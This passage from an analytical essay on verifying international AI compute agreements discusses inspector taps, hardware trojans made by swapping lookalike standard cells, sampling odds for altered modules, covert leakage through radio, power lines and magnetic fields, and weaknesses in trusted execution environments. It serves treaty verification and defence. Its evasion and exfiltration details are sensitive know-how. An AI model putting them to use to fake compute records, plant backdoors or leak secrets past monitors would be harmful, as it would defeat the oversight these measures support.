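A proof shows that a calculation is correct, but not that the host's chips performed it at the stated time or that they did nothing else. The host could spend a month training a forbidden model, then invent records of a permitted job, calculate every result correctly and commit to them. Each proof would pass because each statement about the invented job would be true.

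Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore add an inspector-owned tap that hashes the traffic between servers during the work. The proof must then account for the messages recorded at the time, not messages the host chose afterward. The same requirement applies to reruns inside an evaluation environment, so the audit begins with hashes from the gateway instead of the host's own logs.

Other instruments can't replace this link. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that a power meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran, and relies on reruns and proofs for that. However, the tap that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose records only traffic between servers, not between chips in the same server, so work that stays inside one server would leave no recorded traffic for the proof to explain.

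## Whether rivals can confirm that no hidden channel exists

The taps, gateways and checking machines sit inside the host's building, and the inspector will have built some of them. Before connecting such a device to anything valuable, the host can try to confirm that it has no hidden function. This requires checking almost everything in the device, because a few transistors among billions may be enough to implement one. Alternatively, the host can assume that the device has a hidden function and make sure that nothing it collects can get out. The host would then need to check the walls, cables and people around the device, most of which it already controls.

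### From an open design to a finished chip

An open design lets engineers from both sides check the hardware code and firmware for functions that nobody agreed to. But the hardware code only describes the chip. Software turns it into a layout, a map of the transistors and wires. A factory prints the layout onto silicon, another company may package the chip, and someone mounts it on a board and loads the firmware. Anyone who handles the design along the way could change it. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hidden alterations mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing, before the host has a chip to examine.

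Joint manufacture would extend the checks to the factory. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties evaluate each other's chip designs, test the finished chips, and inspect and continuously monitor fabrication plants. The main aim is to ensure that chips contain the mechanisms an agreement requires, but inspectors could also look for things the chips should not contain.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available checks from design through manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend using several layers of checks and reserving the most thorough for chips whose corruption would do the most harm. A governance module would presumably qualify. The paper also proposes neutral verification bodies and ways for factories to share evidence without exposing their methods. The neutral bodies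 may be harder to arrange, since Petrie and colleagues proposed their flexHEG processor partly because they doubted that the major powers would all trust a neutral inspectorate.

Buying an ordinary commercial chip avoids the wait for a new one but makes the audit harder. According to *COVERT* (2026), existing detection methods need a reference design known to be clean, full access to the chip's design, or changes to the design that make it easier to check. The buyer of an off-the-shelf chip has none of these.

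### Alterations that a microscope can miss

Cankaya and colleagues draw on the survey by Ilhan and colleagues to list some of the hardest alterations to find. A supplier could hide a flaw in a circuit block that the designers bought, or someone could put a different piece of silicon inside a genuine package. A factory could also change the dopants, the atoms added to silicon to control how it conducts, which can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring or layout. No software update can repair any of these alterations once the chip is in use.

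Even a change to a chip's layout can be invisible under an electron microscope. Designers assemble most digital circuits from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, compared the cells in microscope images of four chips, with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometers. Each library contained pairs of cells that look identical or nearly identical but do different things. In most pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. The 28-nanometer chip, whose features are still much larger than those of current AI chips, had the most such pairs, including five that were indistinguishable in the images.

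Dorschel and colleagues then designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor but never manufactured it. In the 28-nanometer version, swapping two cells made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read secrets in protected memory. The owner would notice as soon as a program accessed something it shouldn't have been able to. A backdoor that stayed dormant until it received a signal would be much harder to notice in use, but would need many more swapped cells.

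The remedy adds little to a chip's area or power use if the designers apply it early. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28-nanometer processor without the nine cell types that made up the five pairs, which increased its area by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but the design would no longer contain a lookalike it could be mistaken for. This defense assumes that the original design is honest and that the attacker only swaps cells from the library. Detecting altered dopants would take more specialized imaging, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

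### Opening a sample of the modules

Close inspection is also slow and expensive, and it often destroys the chip, as *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) points out. The host can't take apart the module it is about to install, so it has to open a random sample of modules and make inferences about the rest.

Suppose the inspector delivers 1,000 modules, of which 10 are altered, and the host opens 100. If N is the number delivered, a the number altered and n the number opened, then

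chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − a, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The chance is about 65 percent. With a single altered module, it is only 10 percent.

| Altered modules in 1,000 | Chance of finding one by opening 100 | Modules to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 57 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 1 | 10% | 950 |

The inspector can rely on sampling when it checks the host's records, because a host gains little by falsifying one record in a million. Sampling works less well for a host checking the modules, because a spy may need to alter only one. A host that wanted to install 50 modules would have to order 1,000 and destroy the other 950 to be 95 percent sure of catching a single altered one.

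These figures also assume that the laboratory recognizes every altered module it opens. If it recognized only half of them, the 65 percent would fall to about 40 percent. And if the flaw is in the shared design, every module has it, so comparing modules would not reveal it.

The host can reduce the risk of a leak by shuffling the modules before installing them, so that the inspector can't steer a doctored one to a particular server. This helps most when only a few servers hold valuable data. It helps little in a data center where hundreds of servers run copies of the same model, because a doctored module could reach valuable data from almost any of them.

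Coarser checks can still help a host that relies on containment. Such a host needs to find the parts that could carry a secret out of the room, and these tend to be larger than the parts that could steal it. The host can X-ray every module without destroying it and compare the images with those of a known good example, a method that MIRI describes as established practice for detecting counterfeit electronics. An X-ray won't reveal altered transistors, but it may reveal an antenna, an extra chip or a hidden fiber.

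### Sealing the room

Ordinary electronics also emit signals, so removing the radio parts isn't enough. MIRI cites an experiment in which researchers used a computer's standard memory as a transmitter and sent 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. The host therefore has to search the module and seal the space around it.

MIRI's survey of such defenses considers a host that tries to smuggle data past the inspector's taps. It lists the physical routes by which signals could leave a group of eight server racks and proposes a defense for each. Many of these defenses would also work against a module built by the inspector, and some would be easier to apply in that case.

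| Route | Defense proposed for server racks | Difference for a small module |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Metal enclosure, jamming, antennas that listen for hidden signals | Fewer openings to seal |
| Power cable | Filters, plus added noise | One cable, or batteries if the module uses little power |
| Sound and vibration | Metal panels, air gaps, vibration-absorbing mounts | Less equipment to isolate |
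| Cooling water | A break in the pipe where water falls through air | No pipes if air cooling is enough |
| Optical fiber | Equipment that receives the light and sends it out afresh | The host owns that equipment |
| Hidden parts | Unannounced inspections, X-rays and teardowns | The host can search before installation |

Each opening in the enclosure would have at least two right-angled bends, which weaken radio waves and ultrasound. The defenders could switch off the jammer for an instant while the antenna listens, or subtract the jammer's known noise from what the antenna picks up. Cheap radios have already reduced such noise by 39 decibels, a factor of about 8,000.

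MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The survey is based on three weeks of research, and MIRI expects the parties would want to build a prototype and have specialists attack it first.

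If time is short, MIRI would first defend against radio emissions from ordinary components and signals on power lines, because both can carry a lot of data without specially hidden hardware. Defenders would add protection against more elaborate methods as they came to suspect them and as production of filters increased. A host dealing with an inspector's module would have to change that order and search for hidden parts first, because the inspector could have built special hardware into the module.

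### A tolerable leak for one side is a disaster for the other

The costs in MIRI's survey are low because it allows a small leak. The goal is to limit hidden signals to a few thousand bits per second, since a cheating host could do little at lower rates. But at that limit, a module could still send an encryption key in a fraction of a second.

The Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information, shows how much more the host needs:

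capacity = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. To limit a radio channel one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the defenders must keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 decibels below it. Limiting the same channel to one bit a day would require a signal 141 decibels below the noise. MIRI mentions enclosures, designed to a US National Security Agency specification, that weakened radio signals by 100 decibels in tests. Distance and jamming would have to provide the other 41 decibels. Real transmitters fall short of the theoretical limit, so these figures are cautious, but the difference between the two requirements is the same for any transmitter.

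Some routes that MIRI sets aside as too slow could matter to the host. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through ordinary shielding, and in one demonstration they carried 40 bits a second over 1.5 meters, enough to send a 256-bit key in under seven seconds. Power filters also let slow signals through, because they must pass the mains frequency and usually pass other low frequencies with it. MIRI expects added noise to reduce the remaining leakage to tens of bits a second per cable.

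A signal is useless without a receiver, which gives the host one large advantage. Magnetic signals fade quickly with distance, so the host can put the module in the middle of a guarded building and keep strangers and their equipment well away from it. The inspector would have to smuggle a receiver in, whereas a cheating host in MIRI's scenario could place one almost anywhere on its own property.

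### People and used equipment

The inspector will want to send people to check that nobody has tampered with the module, and those people could carry out secrets that the module can't transmit. Cankaya proposes continuously recording who enters the data center and which devices they touch, and also monitoring the cabling and the outer perimeter. The host could require that each inspection team include people from different backgrounds, who would watch one another.

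The host should also make sure that visitors have nothing to read, so the module should have no screen, status lights or service port. A person can memorize a 20-digit number, which is about 66 bits, so a team of four could carry out an encryption key in their heads.

Used modules are harder to check than unused ones because they cannot safely leave the building. MIRI notes that inspectors who are allowed to take hardware away have practically unlimited time to examine it, which should discourage tampering. The parties could destroy used modules on site with both sides present, but the inspector would then have to look for signs of tampering during a supervised visit, using only the instruments the host allowed into the room.

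The inspector needs antennas and microphones near the servers to detect whether the host is sending out hidden signals, but the same antennas could pick up emissions that reveal the design of the host's models. Cankaya proposes that these sensors send the inspector only an alarm, and that both sides test them. The host would still have to contain each sensor as carefully as the module itself, because each one gives the inspector another possible way to spy.

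### An auditable processor or simple optical parts

Researchers disagree about how much the two sides need to trust in common. Petrie and colleagues want a processor that both can audit, down to its source code. Cankaya instead starts from a question posed in an earlier post: "Can you build a mutually trusted device using only unilaterally trusted processors?" In that approach, each side trusts only its own processors, and both need to agree only on simple parts without digital logic, such as the passive splitters that let each side watch the other's signals.

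An auditable processor would be very useful if one existed. A single device could serve both sides, check complicated rules inside its own case, and depend less on guards, because the case is supposed to resist tampering. But the processor has to run changing software at high speed, so it can't be as simple as the circuits that nuclear researchers built from parts they could see. The parties would also have to show that the factory followed the design. Evidence from Ilhan and Dorschel suggests that the parties could make hidden alterations harder to insert and easier to find, but could not prove that there were none.

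Cankaya doesn't require proof that no hidden channel exists. Under the working paper's rules, a party never trusts a chip that it didn't make and assemble in its own country, even after inspecting it. Cankaya argues that even a successful attack on the inspector's tap would not defeat the system, because the host checks and re-emits every hash the tap sends.

That is true only if the watched fiber is the tap's only way out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this about their gateway, whose whole architecture depends on physical monitoring that they don't attempt to design. The optical parts replace a hard question about chips with many easier ones about doors, cables, shielding and staff, which the host has to keep answering for as long as the module stays in the building. An audit, if it could be trusted, would be mostly finished before installation.

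The approach also requires each state to be able to build its own processors for hashing, comparing and releasing results. These processors can be simple, so an older factory may be enough, but not every state has one. Containment protects the host's secrets, but it doesn't show the inspector that its device is receiving all the traffic. For that, the inspector needs access to the wiring and some assurance that the host hasn't replaced the device.

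Cankaya's approach has the advantage of speed, since it calls for hardware that the parties could deploy in weeks or months, mostly from parts already on sale. Petrie and colleagues expected that strong enough physical security could take several years. Containment also gives the host a backup. If an audit misses a backdoor, a sealed room may still keep the secret in, while a host that relied on the audit alone would have no other protection. Cankaya and colleagues accept that open designs and transparent supply chains would add protection, so the dispute is mainly over whether an agreement has to wait for them.

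### Why trusted execution environments do not settle it

Chip companies already sell what sounds like a mutually trusted processor, the trusted execution environment, which is the general name for the secure enclaves used in the Gemini pilot. It signs the hash of its software with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A remote party can check that signature against the manufacturer's certificate and conclude that a genuine chip is running the agreed program.

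Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, finds today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) too vulnerable for a treaty but sees promise in the technology. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services around TEEs, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the flaws in them.

Manufacturers designed trusted execution environments mainly to keep out other software and dishonest administrators, not a government with a laboratory and possession of the machine. Attackers have recovered keys by placing a device on the wiring between a processor and its memory, and by exploiting predictable patterns in the encryption. Gloria Z counts such attacks among the easier ones in a treaty setting. A host that extracted the signing key could send the inspector valid signatures for a program that never ran.

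Guards and cameras could make those attacks harder, but they can't protect against the manufacturer. Anyone who holds the built-in key, or can certify a new one, can produce a convincing report without having the chip. The largest suppliers of these environments, AMD, Intel and Nvidia, are American. If the United States were the inspector, a Chinese host would have to trust that none of them had helped the US government. If the roles were reversed, a Chinese inspector would worry that they had helped an American host forge reports. Baker and colleagues also count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into AI chips, and warn that insecure chips may need to be replaced.

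The signed hash may also omit settings that can change how the software behaves, even if the software itself is what both sides agreed on. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system, it found that settings outside the measured software could be a source of vulnerabilities.

A signature from one protected environment also doesn't show what the rest of the machine is doing. The operator could run a second environment beside it, and neither could observe what happened inside the other. Gloria Z calculates that if a site with 10,000 chips diverted 1 percent of its capacity this way, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

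Gloria Z thinks most of these problems are fixable. She has considerable hope for open chip designs and points to projects such as OpenTitan, whose work has reached commercial Chromebooks. It is not settled who would make and certify the keys. One proposal is to derive each chip's identity from tiny physical differences that arise during manufacture, so that no company has to install a key. This would address the key problem but would not rule out a hidden circuit in the same chip. None of these measures would stop a protected program from signaling through a power cable, so the host would still need the sealed room.

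### Whether fear of discovery would stop a spy

Even if neither an audit nor a sealed room is perfect, the risk of being caught may deter the inspector from cheating. Cankaya and MIRI both build on the idea of a covert adversary, from a 2007 paper by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. In ordinary computer security, an attacker can fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, but a state that wants to preserve an agreement and its reputation has to avoid being caught even once. The host can therefore keep adding imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

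In Cankaya's version, the checks deter cheating when

p × L > expected gain

where p is the chance of being caught and L is the loss that follows. Cankaya applies this to inspectors who spy as well as to hosts who cheat. But the expected gain is different in the two cases. Let G be the value of success. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run and stop it, the host loses the benefit, so its expected gain is only (1 − p) × G. An inspector that has already copied the host's weights keeps them after being caught, so its expected gain is the whole of G.

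If the loss from being caught equals the gain from succeeding, a cheating host breaks even at a 50 percent chance of discovery, while a thief still comes out ahead at 99 percent. If the loss is three times the gain, the thresholds are 25 and 33 percent. A severe enough penalty would therefore narrow the difference, but it is hard to see what that penalty would be. The host can expel the inspector, publish the evidence and leave the agreement, but it can't undo the theft of a model. MIRI's survey expresses optimism only about catching a cheating host, and says that a defender guarding a secret may lose it through a single mistake.

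Deterrence works better against slow theft than fast theft. Suppose the host has a 1 percent chance each day of discovering a leak. It would have about a 97 percent chance of catching a module that had to transmit for a year, but only a 1 percent chance of catching one that needed a single day. Deterrence therefore helps protect the model's weights, which would take years to leak through a slow channel, but does little to protect a decryption key. If the inspector has obtained an encrypted copy of the model by some other means, a brief leak of the key could give it the whole model.

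The host must also be able to show convincingly that the inspector was responsible for an altered chip. The chip itself may not reveal who made it, and the inspector could blame a supplier, a third country or the host. Neither side proved anything in public in the H20 dispute, so a government might reasonably expect to withstand such an accusation. The host can strengthen its case by having both sides seal and photograph each module on delivery, and by opening a suspicious one only in front of witnesses.

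Cankaya adds that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the system and use only the methods that worked. The host can make rehearsals less reliable by not revealing how sensitive its sensors are, a tactic that MIRI recommends to inspectors. That might deter a cautious inspector, but one that expected the agreement to collapse within months would have much less to lose.
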